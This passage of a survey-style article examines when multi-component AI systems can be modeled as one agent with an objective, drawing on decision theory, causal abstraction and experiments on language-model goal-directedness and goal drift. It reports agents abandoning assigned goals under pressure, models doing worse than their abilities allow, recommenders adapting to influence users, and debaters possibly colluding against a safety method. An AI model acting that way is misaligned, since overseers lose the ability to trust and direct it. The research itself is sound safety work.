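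Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that chooses pizza toppings, with each member able to veto a change. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks one option above the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tests whether a system has incomplete preferences or is indifferent by slightly improving one option. Suppose a system has T and is offered P. If P becomes slightly better for both components, an indifferent system would exchange T for it, but the system with vetoes still refuses. No utility function fits this behavior, because it would have to give T the same value as both the old P and the improved P, while giving the improved P a higher value than the old one.

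Unlike the majority of three critics, this system can't lose credits by going in a circle. Every change it accepts raises at least one component's utility and lowers neither's, so the sum of their utilities rises each time and the system can never return to an earlier draft. It would lose this protection if the controller accepted a change whenever either component voted for it. The critic's vote would then replace P with T, and the planner's vote would replace T with a damaged version of P worth 2 to the planner and 0 to the critic. Both would then vote to restore P, and the circle could start again.

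Wentworth showed that for any finite set of options, a committee with vetoes can represent any non-circular preferences. He therefore suggested modeling many systems as committees rather than as agents with one utility function. A commenter objected that this result depends entirely on requiring unanimity. Under other rules, subagents can produce almost any pattern of preferences, including circular ones, so saying that a system consists of subagents is informative only if we also specify how they interact. Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how they interact. For a repair system, we can usually find the rule governing these interactions in the controller's code.

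Another commenter asked what the committee would choose if it started with neither topping. Wentworth replied that this depends on the committee's internal structure and isn't determined by its preferences. In a repair system that starts with broken code, both components would accept either P or T, so the result depends on which draft the controller presents first. An observer therefore needs the system's code to predict the first draft, but can use the components' utilities to predict which later changes the system will accept.

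Wentworth himself came to reject part of his argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he and David Lorell argue that vetoes make a group miss improvements that all its members want. Their pizza example works equally well with drafts:

| | Value to the planner | Value to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft X | 2 | 1 |
| Draft Y | 1 | 3 |
| Draft Z | 3 | 2 |

Both components prefer Z to X, but the planner blocks a change from X to Y and the critic blocks a change from Y to Z. Suppose half of the runs start with X and can switch to Y, and the other half start with Y and can switch to Z. With the vetoes, the average value is 1.5 to the planner and 2 to the critic. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, half of the runs end with Y and half with Z, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The system then acts like a single agent that ranks Z above Y and Y above X.

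If the system has X in only a third of the runs and Y in the rest, the critic gains nothing from the agreement because it loses Y too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the agreement. If the critic gives up its veto with probability one half, Y is as common as before, Z replaces X, and both components gain a third of a point. They conclude that groups with vetoes have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer.

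A planner and a critic usually can't rewrite the controller, so they can't make this agreement themselves. A developer could change the rule for them, but until then the system's preferences will stay incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the members may not find terms they both like if they disagree about which offers will come.

Thornley argues that a system can avoid losses without complete preferences by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more generally that an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen, if it compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available one. Such an agent can leave some options unranked forever. For a system with X, this would mean accepting Y when it knows that Z will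 come next. But a controller that judges each draft without a record of rejected drafts or a forecast of later ones can't follow these policies.

### When the objective has to be a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Mongin (1994) states the conditions precisely. The group and each of its members must evaluate uncertain prospects by their expected utility, and the group must be indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are.

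We can see why by adding a compromise draft worth 2 to both components. A coin toss between P and T also has an expected value of 2 to each component, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise. The group must therefore be indifferent too, which means its utility for the compromise is halfway between its utilities for P and T. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only weighted sums satisfy all these requirements. A controller that scores each draft by the lower of its two ratings violates them. It gives the compromise a 2 but gives P and T only 1 each, so it prefers the compromise to the coin toss although neither component does.

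Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group maximizes expected utility and derives the form its utility function must then take, so it doesn't show that the group has an objective. It also doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, shows that dropping the assumption that preferences are complete gives a set of weightings instead of one. Such a set describes the system with vetoes well. A weighting that favors the planner ranks P above T, one that favors the critic ranks T above P, and the system changes drafts only if every weighting ranks the new draft at least as high as the current one.

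Pipelines are most likely to violate the assumption that all components share the same beliefs. Components with different beliefs can disagree about a plan's expected utility even if they agree about the value of every outcome. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that a fixed weighted sum of their utilities may then be worse for everyone.

In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

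No fixed weights can produce this policy. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice is best only if her weight is at least two thirds, and giving it all to Bob only if her weight is at most one third. Critch and Russell proved that the weights must change with the evidence. The robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the robot's observations. If both start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

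An executor that has read a second file and a critic that hasn't may likewise disagree about whether a patch will work. If the system handles the disagreement efficiently, its priorities may seem to change from run to run, and an observer who fits one set of weights to past runs will make wrong predictions. However, Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. When components disagree only because they have different information, the controller can make sure both have the file, which may be enough to restore a fixed weighted sum.

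### Pooling probabilities and splitting an agent

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) combines probabilities instead of votes. It models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and defines the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. A linear pool averages the members' probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each member's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

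For example, two components with equal weights may agree on the most likely patch but differ on the alternatives:

| | Small fix | Fix with restructured code | Fix with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Component 2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Each component has an expected utility of −0.375 under its own distribution, −0.417 under the linear pool and −0.360 under the logarithmic pool. Both therefore do best under the logarithmic pool, which gives more probability to the outcome they agree on.

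Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. With only two outcomes, such as accept and reject, a logarithmic pool of two different members can't either. If one critic accepts with probability 90% and another with 70%, any pool of the two gives a probability between these, so the first critic loses. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit all its members, though for some sets of members no choice of weights does so. Even when an agent gains from joining a group, some of its own parts may lose.

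These gains depend on treating a component's predictions as its preferences. An executor that writes faulty code 20% of the time may not value faulty code at all. The pools also only approximate a repair loop. When a critic filters drafts, the loop multiplies probabilities as a logarithmic pool does, but the weights don't add up to 1. A controller that picks one of several executors at random does produce a linear pool.

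Lee and colleagues also proved that we can split any agent into any number of different parts whose logarithmic pool is the original agent, and that we can fix some of the parts in advance. For two parts with equal weights, we can choose any distribution Q as the first part. If P is the original distribution, the second part is P²/Q, rescaled to add up to 1. An executor that writes correct code 80% of the time could therefore consist of two parts with success rates of 99% and 14%, or of two parts with rates of 90% and 64%.

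The executor's behavior fits both of these divisions, so it isn't evidence for either. Lee and colleagues caution that the parts in their theory needn't correspond to any identifiable mechanism or persona inside a model. The planner, executor and critic of a repair system, however, are identifiable, because a developer can replace them one at a time.

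## When one agent can stand in for several components

If nobody interferes with a system, its behavior usually fits several objectives and several ways of dividing it into parts. We can rule some of these out by changing how the world responds to the system. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For a system with several components, we can ask whether the whole responds to these changes as a single agent with one objective would.

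### A mouse on ice

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens if we change the ice, the cheese or both.

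| Mouse ends up on the chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should go right in the first and last cases and left in the middle two. A mouse that goes right out of habit behaves the same way in the first and last cases, so only the middle two can distinguish it from the mouse that wants cheese.

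These changes are mechanism interventions, which change how part of the world works and give the other parts a chance to adapt. For instance, we could make the floor more slippery in every trial and wait until the mouse's behavior settles. Pushing the mouse left in a single trial also changes where it ends up, but it doesn't test the mouse's objective, because the mouse couldn't take the push into account. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) distinguishes the two by timing, since a mechanism intervention comes before the agent settles on a policy and the push comes after.

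Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism interventions to distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it still adjusts its choices to the ice, it values the position for its own sake; otherwise, the position was only a means to the cheese.

A similar experiment could show whether a repair system's objective is the patch itself or a working program. The developer would tell the system that a known good version of the program will run no matter what patch it returns, then add a tool that undoes part of every edit. If the system still works around the tool, its objective is the patch.

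### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. The same goes for most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The finished policy stays the same when the environment changes, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

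If we include the process that created a system, we may infer the objective of the system and its developers together, rather than of the system alone. Suppose users begin to prefer quick patches, and the developers respond by rewriting the critic's prompt. The objective "give users the patches they prefer" describes the components and developers together well. But it wrongly predicts that the components will adapt if users' preferences change during a weekend when nobody edits the prompt. To predict the running system, an observer has to leave the developers out and check what adapts without them.

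### When a simpler model is a faithful replacement

Kenton and colleagues noted that we can sometimes describe several agents accurately as one, but they didn't prove when this is allowed. Jørgensen and colleagues supplied a condition. They compare a detailed model, which contains all the components, with a simpler one in which a single agent replaces several of them. To connect the two models, we need three things:

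1. A matching that assigns to each variable in the simpler model one or more variables in the detailed model. Some detailed variables may be left over.
2. A translation τ, which converts the values of the detailed variables into values of the simpler ones.
3. A translation ω, which converts interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simpler ones.

The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

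P(τ(V)) under y in the detailed model = P(V*) under ω(y) in the simpler model,

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simpler ones. In words, we get the same probabilities whether we intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simpler model. This has to hold when we don't intervene at all, too. If a model has several possible equilibria, both models must have the same set of them.

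The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simpler model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model. Without this requirement, the simpler model might include predictions that no experiment on the real components could test.

A variable in the simpler model is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a best response to every possible setting of the other mechanisms, meaning that it maximizes expected utility in each one. Jørgensen and colleagues call the agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two of those settings. A rock does the same thing in every setting, so it is at most a trivial agent.

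### An actor and a critic that together seek reward

The main example is a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The action leads to state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the reward. (This critic predicts rewards in advance, whereas the critic in a repair system judges finished work.)

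Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its objective. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when its predictions are accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. An accurate critic has an average squared error of 0.21 if the actor takes action 1, but only 0.16 if it takes action 0, because the reward is then easier to predict. The critic's expected utility is therefore higher when the actor takes the less rewarding action.

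Write s₀ and s₁ for the chances that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ for the chances of a reward in each state. The critic's predictions are then

- s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ for action 0, and
- s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀ for action 1.

The actor takes action 1 if the second number is at least as large as the first. These numbers are also the expected rewards of the two actions, so a single agent that maximizes reward would follow the same rule. This holds for any values of s and r, so the single agent chooses the same action as the actor after every intervention on the states or the rewards.

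| Situation | Critic's predictions for actions 0 and 1 | Choice of actor and critic | Choice of a single reward-seeker | Choice if the critic is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 0 now leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward moves to state 0 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both changes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the critic keeps its original predictions of 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor always takes action 1. In the second row, the pair therefore earns 0.7 on average when it could earn 0.9. Someone who had watched only the original situation couldn't have told the two pairs apart, and seeing both changes together wouldn't have helped either.

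The proof assumes that the critic correctly predicts the reward of both actions. In practice, a critic may learn only from the actions the actor takes. If the actor always takes action 1, such a critic will never learn that the reward for action 0 has risen, and the pair will behave as if the critic were frozen. To act as a single reward-seeker, the pair must sometimes try the other action.

The single-agent model has no variable for the critic, so we can't use it to predict what happens if someone replaces the critic with one that makes different predictions. The guarantee covers only the interventions that both models can represent.

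Simplifying in the wrong place can also hide an objective. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that someone could reasonably model the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as a mechanism. A standard analysis of that model implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. This is false, because the actor and critic together choose actions by their effect on the reward.

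Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal for recommender systems. The proposal was to remove the incentive to manipulate users by having the system maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if that model learns from data about past users, it changes when people react differently to recommendations, and the system's recommendations change with it. The system therefore still adapts, indirectly, to how its recommendations influence people. A repair system whose critic learns from user ratings could adapt to its users in the same way, even if the executor never receives a rating.

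### Models that learn of a change only through their prompts

Developers usually deploy language models with fixed parameters, but a planner, executor or critic built from one can still react to a description of a change, unlike the frozen critic in the table. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that when the parameters are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input, which includes the prompt, the context and any external memory.

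Whether this counts as a change of policy again depends on whether we treat a new note in the prompt as part of the model's policy or as just another input. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper raised a related problem, arguing that the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables is arbitrary and that agents capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event. We can predict the returned code without settling this, but we need to know whether information about a change reaches the components and whether they use it.

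A record of earlier attempts in its context can considerably change how a fixed model behaves. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of related tasks in each of four environments, such as a code repository or a database, for 109 tasks in total. They scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without any record of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best method of keeping earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and also updating its parameters raised it only to 51.6%. But with a record in its context, the model often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, which could make it miss a change.

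Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what happens when the environment changes but the goal stays the same. They looked for an unstated assumption behind successful runs, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder, and then made it false. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one still worked. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the prompt described the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models regained 59% to 82% of the loss, with an average of 72%.

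Most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized that something had changed in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. An observer who attributes the objective "complete the task" to these agents and assumes they know about every change will predict too much success. The agents recovered once they were told about the change, which suggests that the objective survived it, although they were working alone and faced only one change at a time.

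Ordinary training may not teach a model to adapt. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on tasks whose environment had changed. When half of the training tasks had a changed environment, its success rate on new changed tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on unchanged ones.

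In a system with several components, information about a change may reach only some of them. For example, suppose an executor can repair a type of bug with two methods, which work 20% and 70% of the time. A critic recommends the method with the better record in a file of past results, and the executor follows the recommendation. Then a library update raises the first method's success rate to 90%. If the system's controller never updates the file, the critic will keep recommending the second method and the executor will keep using it.

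If the controller does update the file, how quickly the system adapts depends on how many results the file holds. With 100 old results for the first way, it takes about 250 new attempts before the average exceeds 70%. If the file keeps only the last 20 results, it takes about 15. The new results will come in only if the executor sometimes tries the way the critic advises against. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how effectively an agent adapts. Here both depend on the controller and the file, while the two language models stay the same.

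### Two components with the same goal

Components can share a utility function without being one agent. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents assigns decisions to the same agent if they adapt to the same utility. They acknowledge that it wrongly counts a human and a robot assistant with a shared utility as one agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a simpler counterexample. Two components each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. In a repair system, 0 and 1 could be the old and new interfaces of a library, where a planner chooses which interface to write steps for and an executor chooses which to write code for.

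| | Executor uses old interface | Executor uses new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Planner uses old interface | 1 | 0 |
| Planner uses new interface | 0 | 2 |

If both components use the old interface, a component that switches alone lowers its utility from 1 to 0. The system can therefore stay on the old interface indefinitely, even though both components would get higher utility if they both used the new one. A single agent that made both choices would always use the new interface. The detailed model has two equilibria and the single-agent model has only one, so the single-agent model isn't an abstraction of the detailed model.

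The pair may fail the test even if it starts with the better choice. Suppose both components use the new interface, and then the value of both using the old one rises from 1 to 3. A single agent would switch, but the pair stays with the new interface because whichever component switched first would get nothing. Until the value rises, the pair behaves exactly like one agent with the shared objective.

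The problem disappears if each component chooses on the assumption that the other will make its best response, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. A planner that expects the executor to follow its lead compares a utility of 2 for the new interface with 1 for the old one, and chooses the new one. If the executor reasons the same way, the new interface is the only equilibrium, and the single-agent model becomes a strong abstraction.

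A developer may be able to bring this about by sending the executor the plan before it writes any code, so that it can follow the planner's choice. The planner also has to expect the executor to follow, and a sentence in the planner's prompt may be enough for that. If each component instead works from an old note about what the other does, both may keep using the old interface, however strongly their prompts state the shared goal.

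### When the parts don't adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a theorem that rules out a collective agent in some cases. It applies when the components behind a decision have independent mechanisms, which means that each component's way of turning inputs into outputs stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system and the world. In that case, no strong abstraction can contain a non-trivial agent in their place, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information on which the decision depends. The proof has four steps:

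1. Take any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, we can produce both by intervening in the detailed model.
2. The components don't adapt, so they respond to any given input in the same way under both interventions.
3. The translation into the simpler model keeps different inputs apart, so the combined decision also responds to any given input in the same way.
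4. The simpler model has to match the detailed one, so its policy is the same in both settings. Since we could have taken any two settings, the policy never changes, and a non-trivial agent's policy has to.

Without the condition about information, a system could seem to adapt when it hasn't. In the earlier example of a router with two executors, each executor always produces the same outcome, but in a model that omits the route, the system's policy would seem to change whenever the mix of tasks changes.

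The theorem is consistent with the actor-critic example, where the critic learns new predictions and the actor responds to them. Fixed components can't form an agent in this sense, however they are connected, so at least one part has to adapt. A system made only of fixed language models and fixed code meets the theorem's condition if we count everything in a prompt as an input. If we count a memory file or a note about the environment as part of a component's mechanism, the condition fails, and we can't use the theorem to decide whether the system is an agent. Even if the parts adapt, they may not form a collective agent, as the example of two components with the same utility shows.

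### Five countries and a thousand voters

To test whether groups can be approximately like agents, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from pollution by their own country up to a point, and is harmed by the world's total pollution. If q is the country's pollution and Q the total, the citizen's utility is

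a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers changed citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might do.

The simpler model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, A × q − B × q² − D × Q². If every country chooses its best level given the total, country c pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

To connect the models, the researchers first estimated D/B for each country from how its pollution changed when only other countries' citizens had new preferences. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of preference changes to estimate each country's A/B from the changes in all citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 other sets.

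They compared three voting methods. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximizes the sum of their utilities. In median voting, the country chooses the median of the citizens' preferred levels. In the random dictator method, one citizen drawn at random decides. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution levels that occur when nobody's preferences change.

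| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For comparison, total pollution under VCG voting with average preferences is about 8.

For VCG, the countries can be proved to be exactly like agents, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, with A, B and D as the sums of the individual a, b and d. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from training the neural network. No such proof exists for median voting, so its low error is a more interesting result. It helps that the citizens vote on a single quantity and each has one preferred level, which rules out the circular majorities that can arise with three drafts.

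However, the low error for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. Once D/B is fixed, setting each country's A/B to 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q) reproduces any pollution levels. The neural network received the preferences of every country's citizens, so a flexible enough network could fit almost any rule that turns preferences into pollution, whether or not the countries respond rationally. A stricter test would calculate each country's A/B from its own citizens' preferences alone, then check whether the country responds correctly when other countries change.

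The random dictator result is also hard to interpret. In any single vote, each country behaves exactly like an agent, because it maximizes its dictator's utility. But its objective changes with every draw, and the network has to predict one number without any information about who the dictator is. Even a perfect model of the probabilities would make large errors. Similarly, a repair system that randomly picks one of several critics for each job might have a clear objective each time but no single objective that predicts its behavior across all jobs.

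### From voters to language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how their framework might apply to language models, though they ran no experiments with these models. They would use it to ask whether a group of language-model agents, each with its own prompt, context and objectives, acts like one agent with a coherent goal. Such a group could coordinate through messages, shared memory or changes to a shared environment.

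One application is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents, because if they colluded, they could form a collective agent with an objective other than truthful debate. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like their theorem could help rule this out. Their current theorem would be difficult to use here because it requires debaters that don't adapt, and language models can adapt to each other through the transcript.

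For a program repair system, the detailed model would contain the planner, the executor, the critic and the messages between them. The simpler model would contain only the bug report, the program's environment, the returned code and a single agent whose objective is to fix the bug. A developer could then change something that appears in both models, such as the specification, or move the program to an older version of the language. After each change, the developer would run the real system many times and compare the code it returns with what the single agent would return.

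The match will never be exact, so the developer also has to decide how much error is acceptable. Jørgensen and colleagues think this depends on the application. As with MEG, the single-agent model can have a low average error and still be completely wrong about one kind of change.

The framework doesn't require perfectly rational components. We can define a rational response more loosely, for example as any policy within a certain distance of the best one, and ask whether the system is an approximately rational agent. For systems with too many possible policies, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating whole policies as single moves in a smaller game and looking for collective agents there.

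A more serious limitation is that their models describe equilibria, in which every policy is already a response to all the others. They don't describe how the components reach an equilibrium, or what happens if they never do. Learning algorithms that adapt to each other can cycle without reaching one. A repair system that rewrites its own prompts could do the same if the executor keeps finding new ways to get approval and the critic keeps learning to reject them. A single-agent model of the equilibrium would then describe a state that the system never reaches.

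## What experiments on language-model agents and teams show

Experiments on language models can show whether attributed objectives predict behavior. Many of them measure task success instead, which is weak evidence of an objective. An executor that looks up stored patches can fix a hundred bugs and still ignore a change in the specification. A system can also fail while pursuing an objective, for instance if the bug is too hard for its executor or the controller drops a file that the critic needs. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the system could do and how its behavior changes with the situation. Most of the evidence so far comes from single models.

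### Performance compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities toward the goal, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose random edits never fix a bug. A repair system that could fix 80% of bugs but fixes only 60% scores 0.75, while one that could fix only 30% and does so scores 1, even though it fixes fewer bugs.

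Everitt and colleagues estimated abilities by splitting larger tasks into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 25 readings of a 10 cm block would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to 0.2 cm. The researchers first recorded how accurately the model estimated one block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

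The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but instead built a poor tower. Most models did clearly worse than their abilities allowed on tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to their full abilities.

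Goal-directedness differed from success in another task, in which models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but the same two models scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built prescribed towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

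The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so a model's score on one task helps predict its score on another. But all the tasks involved blocks, and all the models are now several generations old. A low score doesn't show that a model has no objective. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and an objective that includes a penalty for each measurement might predict the behavior better.

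They tested models without any surrounding system, but the method could extend to a team. Suppose a planner finds the right function 90% of the time, and an executor given a correct plan writes a correct fix 80% of the time. Together they should fix about 72% of bugs. If the system fixes only 54%, its score is 54/72, or 0.75. But the separate tests gave each component everything it needed. In the full system, the controller may shorten the plan before passing it on, so the low score could result from information lost from the plan.

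### Useless keys and mistaken maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in grids where the researchers could calculate the best move. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how often it made mistakes. A habit such as "go right first" would have failed in many of these changed grids, so the results are evidence that the model's objective was to reach the goal square.

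The researchers then added keys. In some grids, the model needed one to open a door on the way to the goal. In others, they removed the door but left the key, or offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. They could tell whether the model wanted to reach the goal or to collect keys only from the grids where the key was useless.

| Grid | Prediction of "reach the goal" | Prediction of "collect keys" | Runs in which the model took the key |
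|---|---|---|---|
| A door requires the key | Always takes the key | Always takes the key | 100% |
| No door | Has no reason to seek the key | Always takes the key | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | No preference for either path | Always takes the key | 67% |

"Reach the goal" is clearly the better description, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without the door. But three quarters of its wrong moves in those grids were toward the useless key, and it favored the path with the key when both paths were equally good. The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. A repair system may have similar habits that show only when several patches are equally correct.

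The same study examined whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. The researchers trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The classifier identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests the model was often heading for the goal but had false beliefs about the grid.

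Some of these matches probably occurred by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. The real grid also explained the model's moves better: 87% were optimal there, compared with 82.5% in the reconstruction. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer, the model's choices didn't change. The classifier may therefore have found information that the model contains but doesn't use in this form.

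### Goal drift over long runs

During a long run, an agent's context fills with its own earlier actions, which can put it in a new situation even if its instructions stay the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with single agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. They explicitly adopted Dennett's intentional stance and made claims only about behavior. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, that called for different stocks than the competing goal of profit.

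The study measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure. If an agent spends 80% of its budget on stocks that fit its goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift is 0.2. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting.

In one experiment, agents received emails and news articles favoring the competing goal over 30 simulated quarters, but no instructions to change goals. Drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents prompted simply to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents prompted to minimize emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other. As in Ozer and Nti's experiments with wrong tests, a small addition to the prompt changed which objective best predicted the behavior.

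In a harder experiment, agents were told to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and then return to minimizing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Across models, failing to sell old high-emission stocks was more common than buying new ones. An agent with the objective "minimize the portfolio's emissions" would sell the old stocks and avoid buying more. The narrower objective "buy low-emission stocks" better fits an agent that keeps its old holdings.

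Arike and colleagues changed the agents' history to investigate what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies itself can appear to pursue an objective steadily until the situation requires it to act differently.

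### Taking over another agent's run

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models showed practically no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximize profits. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal within ten steps. In a variant where the inherited run included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited.

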